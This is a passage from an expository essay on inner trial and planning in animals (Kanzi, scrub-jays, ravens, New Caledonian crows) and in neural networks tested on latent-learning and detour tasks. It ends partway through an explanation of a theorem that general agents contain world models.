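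His discussion of causal knowledge matters more for inner trial. Anthony Dickinson's experiments showed that rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they do not press. But if a brief flash comes before each delivery of food that arrives without a press, the rats learn to press, as if they had judged that either the flash or the lever could bring food. Sterelny refuses to call even this knowledge decoupled, because the rats used it only to press levers.

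Papineau agrees, and suggests an explanation. The rat's perception of a bell is a passing change in its senses that different systems could use. But its knowledge that pressing brings food may be nothing more than its tendency to press when hungry, in which case the rat cannot use that knowledge for anything else. He suspects that most animals store most of their causal knowledge this way.

This distinction makes Sterelny's idea more demanding when applied to inner trial. An animal might be able to respond to a bell in many ways while its knowledge of consequences remains tied to particular movements. To try out an action internally, it needs access to what the action leads to, as well as facts about its present surroundings.

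An animal that tries out actions in an inner model also needs to assess the results. Sterelny doubts that most animals have preferences, by which he means motivation based on representations of the outside world. Because the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, he expects internal signals such as thirst to be trustworthy and simple drives to be enough for most purposes. Spurrett replies that there are limits to how transparent even internal signals can be, and that an animal with belief-like states could gain from systematically tracking what different outcomes are worth. If Sterelny is right, an animal could have a good model of the consequences of its actions and still depend on its current drives to evaluate them.

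### A matter of degree

Sterelny writes, in a passage quoted in *Decoupled Representation*, that decoupled representation "is nothing but very broad-banded response". Responses can be more or less broad, so his definition has no natural threshold and has led to very different estimates of how widespread decoupled representation is. Sterelny conjectures that decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to track one another's mental states. In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2009) argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals and does not capture what is distinctive about beliefs. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this criticism, but grants that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control shades into complex control.

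Counting responses is also a poor measure. According to the blog post, an animal could use long-term memory to decide between only two options, or choose from many by reacting to what it currently perceives. A warbler considering whether to throw out an egg or leave it has only two responses, but it may be trying out both internally.

An animal that responds to something in several ways may still lack a decoupled representation of it. Sterelny's example is the vervet monkey, which may hide from a martial eagle, prepare to fight it or become more alert. The monkey may have one representation of an eagle that it uses in several ways, or it may distinguish a distant eagle from a nearby one and have a fixed response to each. Sterelny replies to this objection in a footnote that the general representation of an eagle is still independent of any one response, but here he assumes that the monkey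 has a general representation as well as the finer ones.

Papineau instead proposes testing whether the same representation leads to different actions when the animal wants different things. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree might climb it when hungry and sit in its shade when hot. Finer perception of the tree cannot explain the difference if the tree looks the same both times.

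This is a better test than counting responses, but it can still make several separate detectors look like one representation with several uses. Papineau notes that the animal may use the sight of fruit to guide its climbing and the sight of shadow to guide its search for shade. Frogs seem to work rather like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and damage to the visual system can impair one ability without impairing the others.

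### Kanzi's imaginary juice

In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (*Science*, February 2026), Bastos and Krupenye tested whether an ape can represent an object that isn't there. Kanzi had grown up in a laboratory and communicated with people using graphic symbols. The experiments concerned secondary representations, which allow a mind to consider imaginary or possible situations that are "decoupled from reality".

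In the first experiment, a researcher pretended to pour juice from an empty pitcher into two transparent cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. Tomorrow's World Today's *New Study Shows Humans Aren't the Only Species Capable of Imagination* reports that he pointed to the cup that still held the pretend juice 34 times out of 50 (68 per cent). An ape that guessed would do at least this well in about one in 130 such experiments.

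To test whether Kanzi believed that the cups contained real juice, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. He chose the real juice 14 times out of 18. A third experiment, with imaginary grapes in two jars, gave results similar to those of the first.

The second experiment is good evidence that Kanzi could tell real juice from pretend juice. By itself, it does not rule out a simpler explanation of the first experiment, that he avoided whichever cup someone had just tipped out. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that some researchers wonder whether simpler explanations could account for the results, although Bastos and Krupenye say they ruled out the key ones.

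The psychologist Michael Tomasello raised a different objection. In The Independent's *Can apes play pretend?*, he distinguishes imagining that juice goes into a cup from keeping up the pretence that it is real. To be convinced that Kanzi could keep up the pretence, he would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* reports that Kanzi often acted as if a make-believe dog or gorilla were biting him. But such anecdotes lack experimental controls, and nobody can now run Tomasello's test with Kanzi, who died in March 2025 aged 44.

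*Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports that Kanzi could keep track of at least two agents while they were out of sight. To do that, he had to represent something real that he could not see, whereas the pretend juice was never in the cup. An animal that works out what an action would lead to must also represent a situation that does not exist, and may never exist if the animal rejects the action.

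The result still falls short of showing inner trial. The researcher's gestures prompted what Kanzi imagined, so his representation may not count as detached by Gärdenfors's definition. He used it only to point to a container, so Sterelny's complaint about the rats that only pressed levers applies to him too. He was also following someone else's pretend actions and did not have to predict the results of his own. The researchers conclude that at least one ape raised among humans has the ability. They also think that it probably dates back 6 to 9 million years, to ancestors that humans share with other apes, but a single ape with such an unusual upbringing is weak support for that. Science News Explores' *A bonobo’s imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend* reports that Bastos hopes to test apes that have not spent their whole lives around people.

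### One content, several goals

Sterelny's idea adds a requirement to the criteria reconstructed from Craik, Tolman and Dennett. The agent must be able to use the same internal content for different goals and actions. Papineau's discussion of causal knowledge suggests that this content must include the results of actions.

An experimenter could test a rat for this with a pedal on the floor that shuts a door. The rat first learns what the pedal does while it has no reason to open or shut the door. Later, a hostile rat appears on the far side, and the first rat should step on the pedal. On another day, there is food on the far side and the pedal lies on the direct path to the door, so the rat should walk round it. A second group, trained with a pedal that does nothing, should do neither.

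As in a detour test, only the rat's first response to each situation counts. Passing both tests would not show that the rat compared its options, so the requirement adds to the demand that predictions decide the choice rather than replacing it.

Evidence from inside the agent could show whether one content serves both goals. If an investigator changed the agent's information so that it predicted the pedal would open the door, the agent's behaviour towards the hostile rat and towards the food should change together. If only one changed, the agent would probably have two separate mechanisms, as the frog does.

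## Do apes and corvids plan for the future?

Kanzi pointed to imaginary juice just after a person had mimed pouring it. Researchers who study planning set a harder task, in which an animal chooses a tool, or a place to store food, hours before the choice can help it and without seeing any cue to what it will need. Most of their subjects are great apes or corvids, the bird family that includes crows, ravens and jays.

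### Preparing without planning

An animal can prepare for the future by instinct, without predicting anything. A bird that flies south in autumn, for example, need not know that winter is coming. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, a field study from 2013, suggests that innate rules for responding to cues are often enough, even for long-distance migration.

An ape that keeps a tool until the next day may also be acting on a present appetite. It may pick up a tool for reaching grapes because it wants grapes now, and still have the tool when it gets a chance to use it. Or it may have a trained preference for the tool, because that tool has led to food before.

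The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis used the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis to focus the debate on present appetite. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, describe the hypothesis as the claim that other animals cannot detach themselves from the present to consider their future drives. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* illustrates it with a person who buys a week's groceries without being hungry. By contrast, a rat that works out a path to food in a maze is hungry at the time.

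The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is about which needs an animal can act for, not how it chooses its actions. The rat in this example would be trying out actions internally, which the hypothesis allows. A squirrel that buried nuts by instinct on a full stomach would be providing for a need it did not feel, without any inner trial. So evidence against the hypothesis is not necessarily evidence for inner trial.

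Many of the experiments are versions of the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving based on an Estonian tale. As *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* retells it, a girl dreams of a pudding she cannot eat because she has no spoon, so she puts a spoon under her pillow in case she has the dream again. To pass the test, an animal has to take a tool in one place and use it later in another.

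### Apes that save tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave this kind of test to great apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from a set of tools. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that two tools suited the task and six did not. The ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, but it could get the treat only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back.

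On average, the apes succeeded only about 30 per cent of the time. An ape that took one tool at random and always brought it back would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and one that sometimes left its tool in the waiting room would do worse. But the best orangutan succeeded in 15 of 16 trials, too many to be due to chance. When the delay was 14 hours, one bonobo succeeded in 8 of 12 trials.

Suddendorf and other sceptics objected that the apes may have chosen the tool for its present value. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) explain in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* that if only one kind of object on offer has ever led to food, an animal that likes that kind will choose correctly without imagining any later use.

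Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out the possibility that reward alone had taught the apes to carry tools. In a further experiment, apes that were new to the tests, but had been through the training, were rewarded if they came back with a hook, without having to use it. If reward alone were enough, these apes should have learned to carry the hook too, but they returned with it on only 2 of 16 trials.

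In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), the Swedish ethologist Johan Lind replies that this control changes too much. The apes in the earlier tests got food directly by using the tool, an easy connection to learn. In the control, a long time passed between picking up the hook and finding a reward that had no clear connection with it. This is a fair criticism of the control, but the result is also a problem for Lind's own explanation. Training had given these apes a reason to value the hook, yet they brought it back less often than his simulated apes did.

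In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath reported that chimpanzees and orangutans could override an immediate drive for the sake of a later reward that required a tool. Lind answers that self-control of this kind is common and that animals can learn it. Bluegill sunfish, shore crabs and great tits learn to pass over small prey when larger prey is plentiful. An animal may likewise learn to prefer a tool to a small treat if the tool has led to a large reward often enough.

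Experiments with tokens, which apes can exchange with a person for food, raise the same problem. In one study, chimpanzees failed to save tokens for a later exchange, which Suddendorf and Corballis cited as a sign of poor foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a 2013 replication, found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save tokens. But the paper notes that after so much training, the apes may have picked the token because it was a heavily reinforced object. Handing it over later could have been another trained action.

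### Jays that store breakfast

Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. In 2007 C. R. Raby and colleagues used this habit to test whether the birds could provide for the next morning. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that the jays stored food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast.

*Episodic memory in animals?*, also from 2025, describes another version of the experiment, which varied the kind of food. In the evening, the jays ate peanuts or kibble in a central compartment and could store what was left in two other compartments. They spent each night in one of these two, and over several nights they could learn that one provided peanuts in the morning and the other kibble. The jays tended to store in each compartment the food it would lack in the morning.

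A trained preference for an object does not explain this result, because the birds had to decide where to put a food, not which food they liked. Instinct is harder to exclude. Suddendorf and Corballis were among the critics who suspected that the jays' skill was only an adaptation for storing food. An inherited tendency to put each food where the bird has not been finding it would produce both results, even if the bird could not think about the future. Canada jays, which also store food, did not show the effect when another team tested them, so if the tendency exists, not all jays have it.

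Later experiments let jays eat their fill of one food so that their appetite when storing food differed from their appetite when recovering it. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, reports that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays both seemed to store food for the later appetite, and calls this clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Squirrel monkeys also passed a test of future need, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail. The review adds that critics do not accept these experiments as evidence of human-like foresight, and that a replication has failed.

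Lind points out that storing food and eating it involve different motivational states. A jay that has eaten enough peanuts may therefore still have an urge to hide them. It would then be acting on a current urge, even though the hidden peanuts would meet a later need.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested planning outside food storing, using two tasks for which ravens have no known predisposition. In one, a raven dropped a stone of a certain size into a box to release food, and in the other, it gave a person a token in exchange for food. Of the five hand-raised ravens, four did each task, because one was too afraid of the box and another had not learned to barter.

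The ravens practised the exchange 35 times. They had only a few practice trials with the stone, and could also learn that certain other objects did not open the box. The next day they saw the box with food in it but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away and, an hour later in a different place, offered a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird chose. The token test followed the same procedure, except that the bird chose from three trays in a row on each trial.

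Of three more experiments, one lengthened the delay to 17 hours, another added a small piece of food to the tray, and the third kept this food but removed the delay.

| Test | Ravens took the stone | Ravens took the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 choices | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, small food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| No delay, small food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

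The birds usually used what they had taken. After the 17-hour delay, for example, they opened the box in 16 of 18 trials. One raven dropped out of the later stone tests because she had discovered how to open the box without a stone.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons for thinking that this was planning and not a trained preference. First, the ravens chose correctly from the start. The five birds had eight first trials between them across the two tasks, and they took the useful object in all eight. Birds guessing among four objects would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. Second, the ravens took the delay into account. They took the stone or token every time when the reward was close, but about 73 per cent of the time when it was 15 minutes away. If they had wanted the object for its own sake, the delay should have made no difference.

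Jonathan Redshaw, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, at first told Scientific American that the results implied that flexible planning may have evolved at least twice. Later that year he joined Alex Taylor and Suddendorf in arguing for a simpler explanation based on the ravens' earlier training. Before their first test, the birds had already used the stone or token to get food, and could have learned that the other objects were useless. Their training had favoured the objects they chose, whereas a rat in a detour test takes a path that its training has not favoured.

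The argument from the delay is also weaker than it looks. Rewards that come sooner generally strengthen a learned preference more, and the ravens took the no-delay test last, after dozens of other trials in which the same objects had led to food. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, concludes that the report does not demonstrate planning and calls for experiments that explicitly test other explanations.

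Osvath and Kabadayi defended their interpretation in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). As Lind reports, they defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently perceive, in domains for which it has no predisposition. The ravens meet this definition, but it leaves open how the animal reaches its decision.

### Lind's simulated ravens

Lind used a computer simulation to find out whether a learner that cannot imagine the future would behave as the ravens did. His learner is model-free, with stored values for situations as well as actions. After each step, it changes two of these values:

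change in the value of the action = α × (worth of what followed − value of the action)

change in the value of the situation = α × (worth of what followed − value of the situation)

The number α sets how fast it learns. The worth of what followed is its inborn value, which is high for food, plus any value acquired through learning. Because of the acquired part, a situation that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding too. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers rely on it. A rabbit that has often heard a click before getting food will learn new tricks just to hear the click.

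In the stone task, taking the stone brings the raven to the box, where it uses the stone to get food. Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the food to 6, and the starting value of every action to 1. The figures below assume that the bird completes the whole sequence on every training trial and that being at the box has no value at first. They leave out Lind's small penalty for each action.

| Training trials completed | Value of being at the box | Value of taking the stone |
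|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 |

On the first trial, taking the stone leads only to a box that has no value yet, so the value of taking it falls. Using the stone then produces food, which gives the box some value. From the second trial on, taking the stone leads to something valuable, so the value of taking it rises. After 35 trials, the number used in the token task, the value of taking the object is 5.98, almost as much as that of the food. Five unrewarded attempts with a useless object lower the value of taking that object from 1 to 0.33.

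Lind converts values into choices with the softmax rule, here with β set to 1. In a choice between the stone and three useless objects,

probability of taking the stone = e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3 × e^0.33) ≈ 0.85

The same calculation for the token gives 0.99. The real ravens chose the stone 89 per cent of the time in the first experiment and the token 99 per cent of the time. This hand calculation is much simpler than the simulation, but it shows how a bird could choose correctly on its first test without predicting anything.

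Lind ran the full sequence of tests with 500 simulated birds. They took the stone somewhat less often than the real ravens, which he attributes to the ravens' long experience with people and objects. Their scores followed a similar pattern across tests. They were high at first, lower when the tray included food and the reward was delayed, and nearly perfect without the delay. Lind explains the last change by how often the birds got food. In the delayed tests, a raven could get food only every second time it chose the right object, but without the delay every correct choice could lead straight to food. The simulation also reproduced the difference between ravens and apes, because the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless.

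A simpler learner that cannot assign value to situations would take the small piece of food instead of the stone. For this learner, taking the stone never leads directly to anything good, and the value of taking it falls to 0.17 after eight trials. The raven results therefore rule out the crudest kind of stimulus-response learning, in which only an immediate reward counts.

The full model does not match all the results from the token task either. Its simulated birds almost never took the small piece of food, but the real ravens passed over the token in 15 of 56 trials and took the food each time. Perhaps they valued that food more than Lind supposed. Kabadayi and Osvath had not measured how much the birds liked each reward, so Lind had to assume values of 6 and 2.

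Kabadayi and Osvath did not report exactly how much the ravens had learned about the useless objects, so he assumed that his simulated ravens had five experiences with them. He also assumed that they already had everyday skills, such as holding objects and moving between rooms, so the model does not explain why a raven keeps a stone for 15 minutes instead of dropping it. The real ravens hid their stones and tokens during the delay, which they had never done with these objects before. Ravens may hide anything they value, in which case hiding the stone would not require a plan. But that would also mean the experiment did not exclude food-storing behaviour as completely as its designers intended.

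The simulation shows that the ravens could have succeeded without inner trial, but it doesn't show that they did. In his paper, Lind concludes only that one cannot rule out associative learning. His university's press release, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, goes further than the evidence allows. Lind also overstates his case when he cites programs that beat masters at Go and chess to show what associative learning can do, because the Go program combined learning with tree search, which examines possible moves before making one.

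His model shows that Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of planning is too broad to settle the question. The simulated birds meet that definition, although they cannot represent a future event.

### Crows with three useful tools

An experimenter can control for learned value by offering several tools that have all led to food, but only one of which fits the problem ahead. Boeckle and colleagues describe a 2018 study that did this with children, who saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued equally. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. Young children can therefore pass an ordinary spoon test by choosing the object they have learned to value.

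Boeckle's team included Nicola Clayton, who had worked on the scrub-jays, and critics of the earlier studies, among them Suddendorf and Taylor. They registered their design in advance. First they taught New Caledonian crows to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser.

The crows then learned that an apparatus they had seen would come back. A crow looked at the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one object from a box, and ten minutes after that it could return to the tube. The crow did best to take the stick when the tube held meat and the box held a bit of apple, but to take the meat at once when the meat was in the box and the apple was in the tube.

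Nine crows began the experiment, but three did not learn to use the tools well enough and two did not learn the sequence. In the test, the other four saw either the platform or the dispenser and had to choose among the stone, the hook, the stick, a ball and some apple. They had never gone through the sequence with these two devices. Each crow had ten trials, five with each device, and would get about two right by guessing. One crow chose correctly 9 times, two did so 7 times each, and one did so 3 times.

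Stored values of the tools cannot easily explain the three high scores. The stick had led to food most often in the preceding weeks, so a crow that went by learned value should have taken the stick. Even a crow that ignored the stick would do badly if it had fixed preferences. Suppose it took the stone on some share of trials and the hook on the rest, whichever device it had seen. Its expected score would be

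5 × share of stone choices + 5 × share of hook choices = 5 out of 10

To do better on average, a crow has to vary its choice with the problem. But the experimenters alternated the two devices, so a crow could also have done well by switching between stone and hook every time. A random order would rule this out.

Another explanation is that the crow had learned to link each device with its tool during training. Seeing the platform could have brought the stone to mind, and the crow would then only have had to keep it in mind for five minutes. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely but admit that they cannot rule it out. They also admit that the crows never took the ball or the apple, which may not have tempted them. But the same three crows did better than chance even if only the three tools are counted as real options.

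New Caledonian crows have also solved problems with more steps. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave crows tasks that required using one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review, the crows planned up to three steps ahead. Knowing how much it valued each object would not have been enough for a crow to choose the right hidden apparatus, so it must at least have remembered what was where. It might still have gone straight from the thought of the food to the tool it needed, without considering the wrong apparatus.

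Researchers also disagree about whether apes can treat two possibilities as alternatives, which they would need to do to compare the results of two actions. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggested that chimpanzees that seem to understand that food could be in either of two places may instead represent food in both. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) reply that in one of their experiments the chimpanzees stopped searching after finding a reward in the first box. An ape that expected food in both boxes would have had a reason to continue.

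### Which results need inner trial?

Each of the main experiments is strong against one simple explanation and weak against another.

| Experiment | Instinct | Present appetite | Learned value of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes saving tools | mostly excluded | not excluded | not excluded |
| Jays storing breakfast | not excluded | not excluded | mostly excluded |
| Jays storing food they have had enough of | not excluded | partly excluded | mostly excluded |
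| Ravens with stones and tokens | mostly excluded | not excluded | not excluded |
| Crows with three useful tools | mostly excluded | not excluded | mostly excluded |

Learned value can explain most of the ape and raven results. Explaining the jay results requires either a specialised tendency to store food or some knowledge of the next morning. Explaining the crow results requires a memory of the particular problem and a link from it to the right tool. None of these results requires the animals to have tried out actions in an inner model, although the crow results come closest, because the crows' choice seems to have depended on what they had reason to expect.

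Present appetite matters least when testing whether an animal tries out actions internally, since it can do so to get food it wants now, but it matters a great deal when testing whether the animal can plan for a future need. One experiment could test both claims. Suppose a crow learns, while neither hungry nor thirsty, that a scoop brings up water and a rake pulls in food, so neither tool has ever satisfied a need. It also learns that it always gets thirsty in one room and hungry in another, and that a coloured light in the morning shows which room it will spend the day in. One morning, after the crow has eaten and drunk its fill, the experimenter turns on a light and offers it both tools for the first time.

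A crow that takes the scoop before a day in the thirsty room, or the rake before a day in the hungry one, has no past rewards with either tool to guide it. Only its first choice counts, and a guess would be right half the time, so the experiment needs a group of birds. If ten out of ten chose correctly, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce that result only about once in a thousand experiments. If they failed, it might only be because they hadn't connected so many separate facts.

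Even success would not show whether the crows had predicted the result of taking the tool or only recalled which tool goes with thirst. To help distinguish these, Boeckle and colleagues propose a control in which the experimenter visibly removes or destroys the platform after a crow has seen it. A crow that has only linked the platform with the stone should still take the stone, while one that has predicted that the stone will be useless should take the apple, if it wants the apple. The experimenter can check whether it does by offering the apple with the tools when the crow has seen no apparatus.

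## Latent-learning and detour tests given to neural networks

Researchers have also given latent-learning and detour tests to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training. The results need careful interpretation, because a network may have been trained on the test or given text containing the answer. The criterion reconstructed from Tolman covers changed goals in its first half and changed routes in its second.

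### Knowing a list without being able to use it

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks mostly fail the first half of this criterion. They think a network learns information in a form that suits the task it is trained on, and often cannot use it later for a task that is different enough.

Their simplest test used 4,096 made-up codebooks, each of which assigned a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. In training, a network read every codebook's full list and saw messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, these messages never used certain input symbols from the list. The researchers then asked the network to encode a message made up only of those symbols, without the list in view.

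The network could recite the list from memory, and it could encode the message when the list was in view. It scored close to zero when it had to encode the message without seeing the list. The test did not let it write out the list first, so a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) that works through a problem in writing before answering might do better.

A second test used facts about 1,000 invented things. The networks had learned 20,000 facts in one direction, such as "X contains Y", and the reverse of all but 200 of them. They still could not give the 200 missing reversals, although they could reverse a fact included in their input.

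The test closest to Tolman's used grid mazes, each with 20 objects. In each maze, a network practised going to 15 of the objects and passed the other 5 many times on the way. The test instruction then named one of those 5 as the goal. Spence and Lippitt's rats had been in a similar position when they ran to water while not thirsty. One group of networks learned from reward and another by copying the best routes. Both groups reached the unpractised objects much less often than the practised ones, and some of their successes probably came from wandering until they found the object.

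The networks' training also required them to reproduce what they observed, so they had processed information about the objects, but not in a form that helped with a new goal.

### Bringing back an old episode

Lampinen and his co-authors then gave the networks a substitute for episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. With each task, a network received one or more relevant episodes from its training, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. Each episode was a document or a run through a maze.

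With this help, the networks did very well on the codebooks and the reversals. In the mazes they reached the unpractised objects significantly more often than before, though far from every time. Neither irrelevant episodes nor training on more examples at once helped with the reversals. The networks also had to learn how to use an episode. When the researchers removed training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, networks with retrieved episodes got only about 12 per cent of the missing reversals right.

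However, the experimenters chose which past episodes to give the networks. They call their method "oracle" retrieval because it always supplies something relevant, whereas a rat has to recall the right event itself. Networks that learned by copying routes received only episodes from the same maze that began at or near their own starting point and included the object. A network could then do well by following the old route until the object came into view. To rule this out, an experimenter could supply an episode that reaches the object by a long route and check whether the network takes a shorter one.

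These networks were small and trained from scratch, so their scores do not measure the abilities of today's large language models. But the experiments show that a system can store a fact, be able to do the task that needs it, and still fail to use the fact in that task.

### Mazes described in words

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on mazes described only in the text of the question. In one example, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50 dollars. The model must choose between rooms 1 and 2, and the correct answer is room 2.

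The text then describes a change to the rewards or to the connections between rooms. In one version, the visitor is dropped into room 3, goes on to room 5 and finds 100 dollars there. In another, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Other versions block a door or add a shortcut.

The changes come from experiments with people, and they distinguish the three kinds of learner in the three-path maze. Suppose each learner has walked through the rooms and then experiences the change without going back through rooms 1 and 2.

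| Learner | Choice after room 5 gains 100 dollars | Choice after the doors change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | room 2 | room 2 |
| Successor representation | room 1 | room 2 |
| Model with the new doors | room 1 | room 1 |

A language model does not learn the rooms this way, because its input contains the whole description when it answers. It therefore has no outdated values or predictions for these rooms to overcome. A correct answer shows that it can combine stated facts, not that it can correct a map it learned earlier.

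In both examples the correct answer changes from room 2 to room 1, so a language model that always switched its answer after any change would get both right. An experimenter could catch this by raising the money in room 5 to only 40 dollars, which leaves room 2 the better choice.

Momennejad and her colleagues tested language models on 15 tasks, using six layouts and several kinds of content, such as rooms or social ties. The models did fairly well on simple layouts, where remembering a described route was enough. On harder ones they invented connections or went in loops. The layout affected the scores more than the choice of language model did. The researchers concluded that the results did not support the idea that language models could plan without special training.

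That conclusion applies to the systems of 2023. Newer language models can do at least part of what the task requires. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 openly available language models two facts, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked about a relation the text did not state, such as how Carol is related to Alice. In most of the 14 settings, which included family trees and age comparisons, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they were not relying on what they had read about particular people.

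This task is easier than planning a route through a maze because it has only two stated links, no rewards and no choice of action. It shows that combining links is no longer the obstacle in short problems, but not how well current language models handle the larger layouts or the blocked doors.

### A taxi forced off its route

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks that had learned their map of Manhattan in training. The networks never saw an actual map, but learned to predict the next turn in lists of directions for taxi rides. Each list gave the starting point, the destination and then the turns, such as north or south-west.

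One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new pairs of starting point and destination. The researchers then replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid rides when they chose the forced turns at random.

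| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The drop from 99 to 69 per cent is worse than it looks. The shortest-route training rides had about 38 turns on average. If the test rides were about as long, then at a 1 per cent chance per turn,

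share of rides with no forced turn = 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

About 68 per cent of the rides would have had no forced turns, and 69 per cent were valid. This rough estimate suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a ride invalid. The network seems to have had something like Tolman's strip-maps, which work well until the traveller leaves the strip.

The network trained on random walks handled detours much better. This may have been because its training routes covered more of the street plan, or because they wandered to their destinations and so included many positions off the direct route. Vafa and his colleagues found a similar difference between networks trained on the board game Othello. After forced moves, a network trained on computer-generated games continued to play almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

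Forcing a taxi off its route also differs from blocking a rat's path because the streets stay the same, so the network does not have to correct its map. It only has to track the taxi's position and produce a route from there to the destination.

### The same taxis in 2026

Vafa and his colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The result had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real street map.

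Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the network and disagree. They argue from its internal activity that it has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position. In the hardest detour test, they replaced the network's turn three times out of four with the legal turn it rated least likely. The network reached the destination in 63.1 per cent of rides, and in 71.9 per cent when they strengthened its internal signal for its true position after every turn.

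Vafa and his colleagues had reported 51 per cent for the same kind of detour. The difference between 51 and 63.1 per cent probably comes from how the two teams ran the test rather than from progress. But two smaller networks trained on random walks did better, at 77.5 and 78.5 per cent. Networks trained on shortest routes still scored only 0.0 and 0.2 per cent, and Beckmann and his co-authors found no comparably accurate map in them.

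The failures of the random-walk network also depended on how unusual the situation was. Its training rides typically started 9 turns from their destination, but repeated forced turns can leave it far away after a very long ride. Under training conditions, it was still at least 20 turns from its destination after making at least 60 in only 0.1 per cent of situations. A rat that knew a maze perfectly might also get lost if someone repeatedly carried it in the wrong direction.

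### A theorem about capable agents

Each of these tests covers only a few of an agent's abilities. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result: if any agent is good at achieving enough goals, its choices alone contain enough information to recover an approximate model of its surroundings.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent can see the whole state. An action may lead to different states, each with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

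Goals can be sequences, such as fetching a key, then opening a door, then returning, and they can offer alternatives. Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If an action leads to a certain state with probability p, then the probability recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most

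√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if p is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent handles goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent handles goals of 1,001 steps but achieves them only a tenth as often as the best agent could, δ is 0.9 and the error is still at most about 0.06. So an agent can often fail at long goals and still need an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

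### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.7. The agent must first press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times, returning to it after each pull. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and gets at most k pellets, or pressed the right button and gets more than k.

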